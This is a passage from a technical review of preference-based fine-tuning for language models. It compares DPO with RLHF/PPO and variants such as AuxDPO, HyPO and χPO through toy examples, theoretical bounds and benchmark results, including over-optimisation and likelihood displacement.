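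| DPO, almost all pairs long–medium | 0.67 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 1.85 |
| DPO, all pairs equally common | 0.21 | 0.48 | 0.31 | 2.17 |
| DPO, almost all pairs long–short | 0.19 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 2.20 |
| RLHF with the true reward | 0.09 | 0.66 | 0.25 | 2.42 |

When nearly all comparisons are between the long and medium answers, DPO correctly learns that the long one is better. But the weak policy can represent this only by favouring length, which makes the short answer, the best of the three, the least likely. The policy then ranks the long answer above the short one although most labellers prefer the short one, an error called preference reversal. Its average reward is lower than before training.

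This reversal happens even though the labels are unlimited in number and follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, and the reference policy gives every answer a substantial probability. Gopalan and colleagues conclude that good coverage by the reference policy isn't enough to make DPO reliable. Their proof applies when β is large and the policy stays close to the reference, but the calculation above shows the same reversal at β = 1.

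The last row of the table assumes that RLHF has learned the true reward. An adequate reward model could learn it even if long–short and short–medium comparisons were rare, as long as there were enough of each. A reward model that could use only length would have the same trouble as DPO, because it minimises the same weighted sum. If almost all pairs were long–medium, it would score the long answer highest, and RLHF would return the same bad policy as DPO. The example is therefore an argument against fitting preferences with a weak model, whether a policy or a reward model.

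### Why the analyses favour different methods

The theorems don't contradict each other, because each result that favours one method assumes a weakness in the network the other method depends on most. Nika and colleagues' mismatch result favours DPO, assuming a weak reward model and an adequate policy. Shi and colleagues also find DPO at least as good under those conditions. They find RLHF at least as good when the policy is weak and the reward is correct, which is what Gopalan and colleagues assume in their result favouring RLHF.

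Nika and colleagues also measure performance by the true reward alone, while Shi and colleagues subtract the KL penalty. This choice can change which policy ranks higher. In the toy case, always answering A gives the highest true reward, but at β = 1 the KL penalty puts that policy below the reference. Ignoring the penalty also lets RLHF set β to zero, which is safe only if the reward model is reliable on any response the policy might produce. Gopalan and colleagues define RLHF's target with the KL penalty but show that DPO can lower the plain average reward, so their example doesn't depend on counting the penalty.

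The two papers' sample-size rates aren't directly comparable, because Shi and colleagues' $d/n$ is a squared error in reward gaps, whereas Nika and colleagues' $\sqrt{d_R/n}$ is a loss of average reward. Shi and colleagues also bound the loss in their own measure of performance. For their two-token task, DPO's loss is at least about $d^2/n$ in the worst case, and the loss of RLHF with the impractical sparse search is at most about $\sqrt{d\,k \log d / n}$. With 1,000 features of which 10 matter, and ignoring constants, these bounds show that RLHF loses less only between roughly one million and 14 million labels. With more labels than that, RLHF's upper bound is higher than DPO's lower bound, so the theorem doesn't establish which method is better.

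### AuxDPO

Gopalan and colleagues propose AuxDPO rather than a return to the full pipeline. It modifies DPO's loss so that a weak policy can move towards the one RLHF would have found, and it still needs no reward model or sampling.

The method relies on the fact that, for weak policies, many different rewards lead to the same best policy. In the example with three lengths, a small shift towards longer answers raises the long answer's probability by as much as it lowers the short one's, and hardly changes the medium one's. Adding the same bonus to the long and short answers therefore doesn't affect which small shift is best. Such a bonus doesn't change the policy RLHF learns, but DPO training pushes the policy to fit it, which distorts the policy.

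AuxDPO gives the bonus somewhere else to go. It attaches an adjustable number δ to each of the $2n$ responses in the dataset and adds it to the implicit reward:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(y_w^i) - \hat r_\theta(y_l^i) + \delta_w^i - \delta_l^i\big) \;+\; \lambda\,\Big\|\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{j=1}^{2n} \delta_j\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_j)\Big\|^2$$

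The first part is DPO's loss with the extra numbers included. The second part is a penalty, with strength λ, on any combination of the extra numbers that would change the best small step for the policy. Without this penalty, the extra numbers could fit all the labels and the policy would learn nothing.

In the example, the true rewards of 2, 3 and 1 for the long, short and medium answers are the sum of two sets of numbers. The extra numbers are 2.5, 2.5 and 1, which reflect that both extremes are better than the middle. The policy's numbers are −0.5, 0.5 and 0, so it now favours the short answer whichever pairs are most common. At β = 1, its average reward is 2.20, compared with 2.00 for the reference policy and 2.42 for RLHF. It falls short of RLHF because the theory treats the policy's shift as small. The match with RLHF becomes exact only as β grows, whereas DPO usually uses β = 0.1.

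Gopalan and colleagues tested AuxDPO on two Llama models and a Qwen model with between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters. In one setting, they trained on part of a benchmark and tested on the rest. In the other, they trained on UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset, and tested on the benchmarks. The baselines were DPO, IPO and DPOP, a DPO variant that discourages a fall in the preferred response's probability. For Llama-3.1-8B, these are the percentages of correct answers on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions:

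| | Trained on UltraFeedback | Trained on MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 25.4 | 25.4 |
| DPO | 27.1 | 46.6 |
| IPO | 31.7 | 47.2 |
| DPOP | 32.6 | 48.3 |
| AuxDPO | 39.3 | 52.0 |

AuxDPO's advantage is largest after training on UltraFeedback, where DPO hardly improved on the original model. AuxDPO also beat DPO on all three models at scoring the better of two responses higher. But with Llama-3.2-1B trained on UltraFeedback, IPO raised accuracy on MMLU-Pro pairs by 14.6%, compared with 12.5% for AuxDPO.

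These results show that DPO's loss can be improved on a static dataset, but they are weaker evidence for the explanation. A large language model has far more parameters than the dataset has responses, so probably only δ = 0 would satisfy the constraint exactly. In that case, the extra numbers can have an effect only because the penalty is soft, and part of the gain may come from fitting individual labels less tightly. The main comparisons also include no RLHF run, so they can't show how much of the gap between DPO and RLHF the method closes.

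## Do offline methods escape over-optimisation?

In experiments, models trained with DPO improve and then get worse, much as they do under PPO. This happens even though DPO has no separate reward model for the policy to exploit and never trains on unfamiliar responses that such a model might overrate. A static preference dataset compares only a tiny fraction of possible responses, and DPO's loss barely constrains the probabilities the policy gives to the rest.

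### A response outside the dataset

Suppose again that every label compares A with B, and that 73% of labellers choose A. DPO's loss then fixes the odds of A over B at 2.83 and leaves C's probability free. These two policies fit the labels equally well:

| | A | B | C | DPO loss | KL divergence from reference | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly A | 0.736 | 0.260 | 0.004 | 0.582 | 0.12 | 0.73 |
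| Mostly C | 0.074 | 0.026 | 0.900 | 0.582 | 3.21 | −0.83 |

RLHF has no labels on C either, but its KL penalty applies to text that the policy itself writes, so the policy is penalised for moving probability to C. At β = 1, the best policy would give C 90% probability only if the reward model scored it at about 6.7, compared with 1 for A. If the reward model scored C at 0, C would get about 1%. This protection weakens as β falls. At β = 0.1, C would get 90% with a score of only about 1.5.

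Whether DPO training ends up near the bad policy depends on how the responses share parameters. If A, B and C each had their own parameter, gradient descent would raise A's, lower B's and leave C's alone, and C's probability would finish at 0.018, just below where it started. But a language model uses the same parameters for every response, so a change that favours A over B also changes C's probability, in a direction that depends on what C has in common with A and B. The loss doesn't correct this change.

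*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) argues that offline preference losses don't determine a single policy. There are far more possible responses than comparisons, so under mild conditions infinitely many policies minimise the loss, and some of them favour responses outside the dataset. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues tested this by training a small recurrent network on an artificial task with a single preference pair. They used DPO, IPO and SLiC, a related method whose loss stops widening the gap between the preferred and rejected responses once it reaches a set margin. All three methods moved substantial probability to sequences outside the data. Repeated DPO runs distributed that probability differently, as one would expect if the loss doesn't determine where it goes.

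### Win rates that rise and fall

Rafailov and colleagues also carried out the first systematic study of over-optimisation in offline methods. They trained Pythia language models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 preference pairs of Reddit summaries. They trained each size with DPO, IPO and SLiC at seven values of β, which gave a range of KL divergences. These methods have no separate proxy reward, so the usual definition of over-optimisation doesn't quite fit. The researchers instead looked for a fall in quality as the policy moved further from the reference. They measured quality by how often GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to the one in the dataset, on 256 held-out prompts.

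For all three methods, the win rate rose with KL divergence and then fell. With a small β, most of the 6.9-billion-parameter runs did best after only a quarter of one pass through the data, then lost quality while their KL divergence kept growing. Repeated passes over the same pairs therefore can't fully explain the decline.

The smallest model moved furthest from the reference and began to over-optimise almost at once. The two larger models did much better. IPO stayed closer to the reference than DPO at the same β, and at the largest size it showed little or no decline, which supports aiming at a fixed gap. DPO and SLiC produced similar curves on another model, Gemma 2, with a dataset about helpful and harmless answers.

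They then fitted Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning formula, $d(a - b\log d)$, to the win rate instead of the gold reward, where $d$ is again the square root of the KL divergence. Its typical error was half that of a quadratic in the KL divergence itself. But a quadratic in $d$, which Gao and colleagues used for best-of-N, fitted about as well. The results therefore support a win rate that rises and then falls as $d$ grows, but they don't show that DPO follows the same law as PPO.

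Length accounts for only part of the problem. DPO tends to exaggerate a dataset's preference for long answers, so the researchers tried a version that penalises length. On the 2.8-billion-parameter model, this changed the relation between KL divergence and win rate, but quality still fell at high divergences, possibly by more than before. At low divergences, the penalised model did worse than ordinary DPO. Length alone predicted the implicit reward of newly written summaries best for small models and for policies held close to the reference. The researchers suggest that a model with little capacity, or one held close to the reference, relies on the simplest feature that fits the labels.

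The usual training statistics did not reveal over-optimisation. For DPO and SLiC, neither the loss nor the implicit reward's accuracy at picking the preferred response was clearly related to the win rate. IPO's accuracy seemed weakly related to it, but only because larger models were better at both tasks. A reward model's accuracy is an equally poor guide in RLHF. The study included no PPO runs, so it shows that offline methods over-optimise but not whether they do so more than RLHF.

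### When the preferred response loses probability

DPO can lower the probability of the response that labellers preferred. Its loss decreases as the gap between the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses widens, which can happen when both become less likely but the rejected one falls faster. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement. They call it benign if the lost probability goes to responses as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones.

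They trained models on one prompt at a time to rule out complicated causes. Each prompt asked whether the model agreed with a statement, and the preferred and rejected answers were each one token long. The table gives the largest fall in the preferred token's probability during training, averaged over ten prompts.

| Model | Trained to prefer | Probability of preferred token | Tokens that gained |
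|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes; other forms of No |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | Yes, Yeah; other forms of No |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never; other forms of Sure |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Other forms of Yes |

The last row has the largest fall in probability, but it is harmless because the probability went to the same word with different spacing or capitals. The first three rows are worse because some of the probability went to tokens with a different or opposite meaning. In each of these rows, the preferred and rejected tokens meant nearly the same thing.

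A language model summarises the text so far as a list of numbers, called the hidden embedding, and each token has its own list. The better a token's list matches the hidden embedding, the more likely the model is to choose that token. Training on a preference pair moves the hidden embedding in the direction of the preferred token's list minus the rejected token's list.

Suppose each list is a single number for agreement, with Yes at 1, No at −1 and Never at −2. No minus Never is +1, so training the model to prefer No over Never makes the hidden embedding more agreeable. If the initial probabilities are 0.60 for No, 0.30 for Never and 0.10 for Yes, a shift of one unit changes them to 0.41, 0.08 and 0.51. The odds of No over Never have risen from 2 to 5.4, as DPO requires, and the model's most likely answer is now Yes. (Real training also adjusts the tokens' own lists, which this example holds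 fixed.)

Longer responses have a hidden embedding at every token. Razin and colleagues add these up into a total $H_w$ for the preferred response and $H_l$ for the rejected one, and define the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score as

$$\mathrm{CHES} = \langle H_w, H_l\rangle - \|H_w\|^2$$

The first term is the inner product of the two totals, which is large when the model represents the two responses similarly. The score correctly ranked groups of 512 pairs from UltraFeedback by how much probability their preferred responses lost during DPO training. In the groups with the lowest scores, the preferred responses gained probability. The number of edits separating two responses, which earlier researchers had proposed as a warning sign, didn't predict the losses.

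A safety experiment shows how much harm this can do. Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct each wrote two answers to each unsafe prompt, and each model was then trained with DPO to prefer refusals. Llama's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma's from 80.5% to 54.8%. For over 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals, so the label only ranked one refusal above another. A general reward model broke these ties, and breaking them at random gave similar results.

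Those pairs contained almost no information about safety, so the experiment is partly a warning about careless data. It also doesn't show what PPO would have done with a reward model fitted to the same labels. But the setup is realistic, because developers who want to improve an already cautious model will often collect such pairs.

A fall in the probability of preferred answers is sometimes a good sign. Suppose the true reward rises with length, so that a short, a medium and a long answer have rewards of 1, 2 and 3, and the reference policy gives each a probability of one third. Labellers compare only the short and medium answers. A policy that represents rewards through length alone will extend the pattern to the long answer, and at β = 1 it gives the three answers probabilities of 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67. The preferred medium answer falls from one third to 0.24 because the long answer, which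 is better but was not labelled, becomes more likely.

*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) reproduces this kind of extrapolation in a simulation with 100 responses described by 16 features. Only half of the responses were labelled, and both DPO and reinforcement learning made the best unlabelled response more likely and preferred responses less likely. Without the shared features, DPO still moved probability to unlabelled responses, but regardless of their quality. Rafailov and colleagues expect preferred responses to lose some probability when the reference policy was fine-tuned on them, since any move away from that policy makes its typical text less likely. In their runs, win rates first rose and then fell as the preferred responses lost more probability. A drop in the probability of preferred responses is therefore a poor warning sign unless one also checks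 which responses became more likely.

### How much the data must cover

Coverage theory describes how far a policy can move towards responses that the data barely includes. Song and colleagues assume that the reference policy wrote the stored responses, and measure coverage by the largest factor by which a policy can raise the probability of any response:

$$C = \max_{\pi,\,x,\,y}\; \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

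In the toy case $C$ is 50, because a policy that always answers C makes that answer 50 times as common as before. Global coverage takes the maximum over every policy. Local coverage takes it only over policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference, so its value, $C_{\text{KL}}$, can't be larger. Let ε be the average squared error of the learned reward on the reference policy's responses. Measured by true reward minus the KL penalty, and ignoring constants, the shortfalls are at most

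$$\text{DPO:}\;\; C\sqrt{\varepsilon} \qquad\qquad \text{RLHF:}\;\; C_{\text{KL}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}$$

A simple example proves that DPO needs global coverage. Suppose the reference policy never answers C, and training leaves the implicit rewards of A and B both 0.1 too low. This doesn't affect the DPO loss, which depends only on the difference between the two rewards. But at β = 0.1, the error leaves A and B with only 37% of the probability they should have, and the other 63% goes to C. The KL divergence from the reference policy is then infinite, because that policy gives C no probability.

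In RLHF, the KL penalty on sampled text limits how far the policy can drift from the reference model, as long as the reward model's scores are bounded. If they lie between −R and R, the best policy has a KL divergence of at most 2R/β, where β is the weight of the penalty. The comparison makes no matching assumption for DPO, which Song and colleagues defend by pointing out that developers routinely clip or normalise reward scores. They also show that DPO would have the same guarantee if one first discarded every policy too far from the reference. This suggests that the decisive difference is control over the KL divergence, which doesn't strictly require a separate reward model.

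These bounds can't predict how large the difference will be in practice. Language models give almost every response some probability, so global coverage holds, but with an extremely large $C$. An answer of 100 tokens, each with a probability of one half, has a probability of about $10^{-30}$. Local coverage is hardly better in the worst case. A policy with a KL divergence of only 5 could give that answer more than 7% of the time, about $10^{29}$ times as often. Song and colleagues acknowledge that a limited KL divergence can permit exponentially large probability ratios.

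Their proposal, hybrid preference optimization (HyPO), adds the missing penalty to DPO. At each step, the policy generates some new responses, which need no labels or reward scores, and training uses them to estimate and reduce the KL divergence from the reference. In the toy case, a very small penalty of this kind selects one of the many policies that minimise the DPO loss, with probabilities of 0.723, 0.255 and 0.022 for A, B and C. The penalty keeps C about as rare as it was, but carries no information about whether C is good.

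On Reddit summaries, with three random seeds for each model, HyPO beat DPO and stayed closer to the reference:

| Pythia model | Win rate, DPO | Win rate, HyPO | KL, DPO | KL, HyPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion parameters | 42.2% | 46.4% | 44.9 | 27.1 |
| 2.8 billion parameters | 44.4% | 50.5% | 69.0 | 49.0 |

For general chat, the researchers trained the last four layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. On MT-Bench, a test of conversation, DPO lowered the model's score from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO lowered it only to 8.09. HyPO also had a higher length-adjusted win rate than DPO on AlpacaEval 2 (30.7% compared with 28.4%). HyPO needs no reward model or value network, but unlike DPO, it has to sample from the model during training. Its win rates on summaries were still below published PPO results, so the KL penalty probably isn't PPO's only advantage. Song and colleagues suggest that a separate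 reward model may generalise better than an implicit one.

### Remedies that keep training offline

Many variants of DPO add a supervised fine-tuning term that raises the probability of the preferred responses. This works well in the toy case because, among the policies that fit the labels on A and B, the term favours those that take probability away from C. In the refusal experiment of Razin and colleagues, it also stopped the refusal rate from falling.

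Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) show in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* that such a term doesn't protect against over-optimisation in general. They analyse a version that raises the probability of the reference policy's responses. Earlier guarantees for it assume convexity, meaning that if the network can represent two policies, it can also represent any average of them. The guarantee fails without this property, which language models lack. The term still looks like a useful safeguard in practice, since a counterexample shows only that it can fail.

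Razin and colleagues obtained higher refusal rates by filtering the data than by adding a supervised term. They kept the 5% of pairs with the lowest CHES scores, adjusted for length. Keeping up to 15% worked similarly, but the refusal rate fell when they kept more. Discarding at least 85% of the labels is wasteful, though many of the discarded pairs ranked one refusal above another. DPO on a separate set of pairs, written by a varied group of models and labelled by people, caused no displacement.

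Many runs in the study by Rafailov and colleagues would have produced better models if they had stopped after a quarter of the data. Knowing when to stop is difficult because neither the loss nor the implicit reward's accuracy showed when quality peaked. A developer has to generate text from several checkpoints and have people or a judge model compare it. This takes much less work than running PPO, but it requires judgments from outside the fixed dataset, and a judge with the same biases as the labels could miss the decline.

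In 2026, Yang and colleagues proposed a constrained method with a variant that needs no reward model. They proved this variant equivalent to a constrained form of RLHF, provided that training meets a condition on the log odds within labelled pairs. Increasing the margin between A and B would not constrain C any further, so this remedy addresses wrong rankings inside the dataset but not drift outside it.

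**A stronger penalty.** Huang and colleagues argue that KL divergence is too weak a measure of how far the data can be trusted. Their method, χ²-preference optimization (χPO), changes one function in DPO's loss. With $z$ for the ratio of the policy's probability to the reference policy's, the implicit reward becomes

$$\hat r = \beta\,(z + \log z) \qquad \text{instead of} \qquad \hat r = \beta \log z$$

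With the extra $z$, a large increase in probability requires a much larger reward gap. For example, if β = 0.1 and the rejected response keeps its reference probability, a reward gap of 1 multiplies the preferred response's probability by about 22,000 under DPO and by about 9 under χPO.

The change amounts to adding a penalty on the chi-squared divergence, which is half the average of $(z-1)^2$ under the reference policy. For the mostly-A policy, the chi-squared divergence is 0.11, close to the KL divergence of 0.12. For the mostly-C policy, chi-squared is 19.8 and KL is only 3.2. Huang and colleagues prove that the chi-squared divergence limits how much a reward's average error can grow when the policy moves away from the responses used to fit the reward. Penalising this divergence therefore discourages large shifts towards responses that the data barely covers.

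Suppose training on other labels has led to the same mistake as before, an implicit reward of 3 for C. At β = 0.5, the policy from χPO's formula chooses C only 9% of the time and has an average true reward of 0.61, compared with 66% and −0.36 for DPO's formula. But χPO's caution would make it worse than DPO if C's implicit reward were correct, with an average true reward of 0.74 compared with 0.88.

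The guarantee compares χPO's policy with any other policy π*. Ignoring constants, and with β chosen to suit π*, the shortfall in average true reward is at most

$$V e^{2R}\sqrt{\frac{C^{\pi^*}\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}, \qquad C^{\pi^*} = \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\!\left[\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

Here $n$ is the number of comparisons, $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies the network can represent, δ is the chance that the guarantee fails, $R$ is the largest true reward and $V$ limits the gaps in implicit reward. The coefficient $C^{\pi^*}$ measures coverage of π* alone. In the toy case it is 2 for a policy that always answers A and 50 for one that always answers C, so matching the second policy would take 25 times as many labels. DPO's comparable bounds depend on the worst-covered policy, even when the goal is only to match a well-covered one.

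Huang and colleagues also construct a case in which no β makes DPO work well. With 1,000 comparisons and a β of about 0.07, DPO can give half its probability to a bad response that the reference policy produces once in 2,000 samples. χPO's formula gives that response about 0.4%. A larger β would reduce this risk for DPO, but in the full construction it also keeps the policy too close to the reference policy to match a good response that the data covers well.

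The guarantee assumes that the labels follow the Bradley–Terry model, that the reference policy generated both responses in every pair, that the network can represent the best policy under the combined penalty, and that training finds the best fit. Many public datasets fail the second condition. The factor $e^{2R}$ is also large, about 22,000 when the largest reward is 5, although Huang and colleagues note that all earlier bounds of this kind contain it. The best β depends on quantities that nobody can observe. A default β proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$ can be set without knowing them, but it replaces $\sqrt{C^{\pi^*}}$ in the bound with $C^{\pi^*}$.

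## Which method wins when both learn from the same preference data?

PPO has outperformed DPO in most direct comparisons since 2024, by a small margin on chat and a larger one on code. DPO won the first comparison, in 2023. The results depend heavily on how carefully the researchers tuned each method. Some of the largest gaps also come from tests in which PPO received feedback that no fixed preference dataset contains.

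### DPO's early lead

*Direct Preference Optimization* tested DPO on three tasks. In the most controlled one, GPT-2-large had to continue film reviews with positive sentiment. A sentiment classifier labelled the preference pairs and also served as the true reward. The researchers trained models with each method at several settings and plotted true reward against KL divergence. DPO earned more reward than PPO at every divergence, even when PPO trained on the true reward.

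That last result is more informative about PPO's training than about DPO. PPO with the true reward was optimising the penalised objective, and no policy can earn more true reward at a given KL divergence than the exact optimum of that objective. If DPO came closer to that optimum, PPO must have stopped well short of it.

In a test on summarizing Reddit posts, DPO and PPO started from the same fine-tuned version of GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO. On news articles, which neither method had trained on, the figures were 36% for DPO and 26% for PPO. PPO scored lower even though it had also trained on extra unlabeled Reddit posts.

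In a direct comparison, people preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58% of the time. In the same comparison, GPT-4 chose DPO's summaries 47% of the time when the prompt asked only which was better, so PPO would have won. DPO's share rose to 54% when the prompt also asked which was more concise. The researchers had noticed that GPT-4 favored longer, more repetitive summaries than people did, and they used the second prompt for their main results.

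The DPO researchers did not train their own PPO model for the third task, dialogue. They tried a public PPO model but found no prompt or sampling setting that made it better than the base Pythia-2.8B. They therefore used best-of-128 sampling as a rough stand-in for PPO, and DPO did about as well or better. This result is useful evidence about how well DPO works, but it provides hardly any evidence about PPO.

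A weak reward model may partly explain why PPO did worse than DPO on summaries. DPO also beat best-of-N sampling on that task. Best-of-N uses the reward model without reinforcement learning, so poor PPO training can't explain that result. But a weak reward model can't explain the sentiment task, where PPO did worse than DPO even with a perfect reward model.

### What tuning does for PPO

In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) looked for the settings that had been limiting PPO's performance. They began with a standard implementation that used batches of 64 responses. Then, one at a time, they normalised the advantages within each batch, enlarged the batches, and updated the reference policy as a slow running average of the trained policy. The last change loosens the KL penalty, because the policy no longer has to stay close to its starting point.

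The table shows the effect on dialogue with Llama 2 7B and on two sets of programming problems with CodeLlama 34B. The dialogue score comes from a reward model not used in training. The code score is the share of problems solved in 5 attempts (APPS, introductory level) or 1,000 attempts (CodeContests).

| | Dialogue | APPS | CodeContests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 0.532 | 38.6% | 12.0% |
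| Basic PPO | 0.706 | 18.0% | 7.7% |
| With normalised advantages | 0.716 | 38.1% | 15.4% |
| And large batches | 0.716 | 42.3% | 19.6% |
| And a moving reference policy | 0.718 | 44.4% | 21.4% |

PPO's settings determine whether it helps or does serious damage on code, but they hardly matter on dialogue, where basic PPO already achieved nearly all of the gain. Bad settings of this kind are therefore a poor explanation for PPO's worse results on chat.

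The dialogue test used HH-RLHF, Anthropic's 170,000 human comparisons of helpful and harmless answers. DPO scored 0.611, improving on the fine-tuned model by less than half as much as PPO did. The difference was much smaller when GPT-4 judged each method's answers against the dataset's preferred answers. PPO's won 57% of the time and DPO's 55%. In a direct comparison, GPT-4 chose PPO's answer in 42% of cases and DPO's in 30%, and called the rest ties. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026), a recent overview, still relies on this direct comparison as evidence that PPO does better.

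### Responses outside the dataset

Xu and colleagues also give a theoretical reason for preferring PPO. They prove that when the reward model fits the labels as well as possible, any policy PPO can reach also minimises the DPO loss. DPO can therefore reach every bad policy that PPO could find by exploiting reward errors, and they add that it can also reach some that PPO can't. Their example resembles the mostly-C policy from the toy case, except that the reference policy gives the third response no probability, so the KL penalty rules that policy out for PPO.

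The second claim depends on that zero. A real language model gives every response some probability, so the two methods could reach the same set of policies, because any DPO policy is optimal for its own implicit reward. The remaining argument is that training tends to find different policies with each method. In a small simulation with eight prompts and eight responses, DPO raised the probability of one unlabelled response from 0.11 to 0.23. The learned reward model also overrated unlabelled responses, but the KL penalty kept PPO from favouring them.

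To see whether this matters for real models, they trained Llama 2 7B on SafeRLHF, a dataset with separate labels for safety and helpfulness. They preferred the safer answer in each pair unless both were safe, in which case they preferred the more helpful one. The table's first row is a model fine-tuned on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset. Helpfulness is scored relative to Beaver, a model released by SafeRLHF's creators. Both measures come from separate evaluation models.

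| Training | Safe answers | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on Alpaca | 41.6% | −2.62 |
| DPO | 55.4% | −4.19 |
| DPO after fine-tuning on the dataset's safe answers | 71.8% | −1.62 |
| The same, without pairs of two unsafe answers | 80.8% | 2.46 |
| The same, also without pairs of two safe answers | 95.8% | −2.86 |
| Iterative DPO, fourth round | 99.9% | −2.96 |
| PPO | 99.5% | 1.69 |
| PPO after fine-tuning on the dataset's safe answers | 99.6% | 4.47 |

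DPO's safety rate varied by 40 percentage points depending on how the data was prepared, while PPO did well from either starting point. Iterative DPO, a form of online DPO that refreshes its pairs once per round, matched PPO on safety but made the model much less helpful. The paper's main benchmark lists DPO at 95.8% safe with a helpfulness of −2.86, although the less heavily filtered version was more helpful than PPO without the extra fine-tuning. Neither version of DPO matched PPO on both measures, so PPO's advantage here looks real.

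### Code, with tests as the judge

Xu and colleagues report their most dramatic results on code, but these results don't show which method wins when both learn from the same preference data. PPO's reward came from running programs against test cases, not from a reward model trained on preferences. A program earned 10 if it passed every test and 0 otherwise, so PPO received a nearly perfect new judgment of each sample it generated.

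On APPS, they compared PPO with iterative DPO, which learned from five sampled programs per problem, sorted by the same tests. If the model found no correct program, a correct solution from the dataset took its place. These are the shares of introductory problems solved within five attempts:

| CodeLlama | Fine-tuning only | Iterative DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 30.0% | 20.9% | 29.4% |
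| 13 billion | 33.7% | 33.0% | 36.4% |
| 34 billion | 38.6% | 34.2% | 44.4% |

PPO improved only the two larger models, and iterative DPO made all three worse. On CodeContests, the 34-billion-parameter model generated 1,000 programs per problem and submitted ten. It solved 22.4% of the test problems after PPO, 15.2% after fine-tuning alone, and 3.2% after iterative DPO.

Plain DPO, trained on the dataset's own correct and incorrect programs, solved none of the problems. After one pass through the data, it produced many meaningless snippets. This is the only code result in which DPO used a fixed set of pairs, and the zero score suggests that the training run failed. The result shows that DPO can fail on code, but it is a poor estimate of how well DPO does when training works. PPO's win also doesn't show that a reward model fitted to those pairs would have beaten DPO, since PPO never used one.

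### One dataset, one model, two algorithms

*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) provides the cleanest comparison of the full methods. Ivison, Wang and colleagues started both from Tülu 2 13B, an open model already trained with supervised fine-tuning, and used the same preference pairs for both. PPO's reward model also had 13 billion parameters, and PPO's prompts came from the same dataset as the pairs. They ran this comparison on five datasets of at most 60,908 pairs each and evaluated the resulting models on 11 benchmarks.

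The first two columns give the average over six categories of benchmark. The others give PPO's score minus DPO's.

| Preference data | DPO | PPO | Reasoning | Coding | Safety | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 | 0.0 | +4.0 | +0.6 | −2.0 |
| Chatbot Arena 2023 | 54.7 | 55.9 | −1.0 | +0.5 | +12.1 | −2.7 |
| HH-RLHF | 57.8 | 57.9 | +1.0 | +1.7 | −0.6 | −2.0 |
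| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 | +5.4 | +6.6 | −0.7 | −8.0 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 | +1.1 | +1.8 | −0.1 | +2.2 |

PPO had the higher average on all five datasets, and the mean difference of 0.7 points was statistically significant. The averages by category are less dependable. PPO's mean advantage of 2.3 points in safety comes almost entirely from Chatbot Arena, whose volunteers seem to have preferred more toxic answers. Its advantage of 1.3 points in reasoning comes mostly from Nectar. Only coding improved on every dataset, by 2.9 points on average, and truthfulness fell on four of them.

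Ivison and colleagues noticed that the PPO models were far more likely to write out intermediate steps on reasoning problems, even without examples to copy. This may explain part of the gain in reasoning.

The data mattered far more than the algorithm. With DPO alone, average scores ranged from 51.5 with the 2024 Chatbot Arena data to 61.0 with UltraFeedback. The fine-tuned model scored 56.8 before DPO, and two of the 14 datasets made it clearly worse. On this evidence, a developer would gain more from collecting better preference pairs than from switching to PPO.

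Improving the reward model did little to improve the PPO policy. Increasing the reward model's size from 13 to 70 billion parameters raised the gain from best-of-16 sampling from 5.8 to 10.3 points. But the PPO policy's average score rose only from 62.2 to 62.8, and most of that increase came from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where accuracy went from 53% to 58%. Training the 13-billion-parameter reward model on a larger mixture of datasets raised its score on a reward-model benchmark from 61.0 to 79.8, but the resulting policy was slightly worse.

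Extra prompts helped PPO only when they closely matched the test. With prompts from GSM8K's training set and a 70-billion-parameter reward model, PPO reached 62% on GSM8K, compared with 46% before preference training. Adding a broad mix of mathematics and coding prompts to the UltraFeedback prompts lowered the overall average. DPO can't use unlabelled prompts, so PPO has an advantage when prompts close to the target task are available.

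The paper's text and results table disagree about Llama 3 8B, a newer base model. The text reports that DPO did better than PPO, but the table gives DPO 64.1 and PPO 64.9, or 65.8 with the larger reward model. The table is consistent with the 13-billion-parameter results, so the text is probably wrong.

### Fresh samples at the same distance from the start

A policy that has moved further from the reference might score higher just because it has been optimised more. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) controlled for this in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* by comparing policies at the same KL divergence from the reference. They also trained the online and offline versions with the same loss, IPO, and labelled the online version's new pairs with a preference model fitted to the fixed dataset.

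The policies and the preference model each had 770 million parameters. An 11-billion-parameter model stood in for the human labellers and evaluated the results on 2,048 prompts. The four datasets covered summaries, helpfulness, harmlessness and Chatbot Arena conversations.

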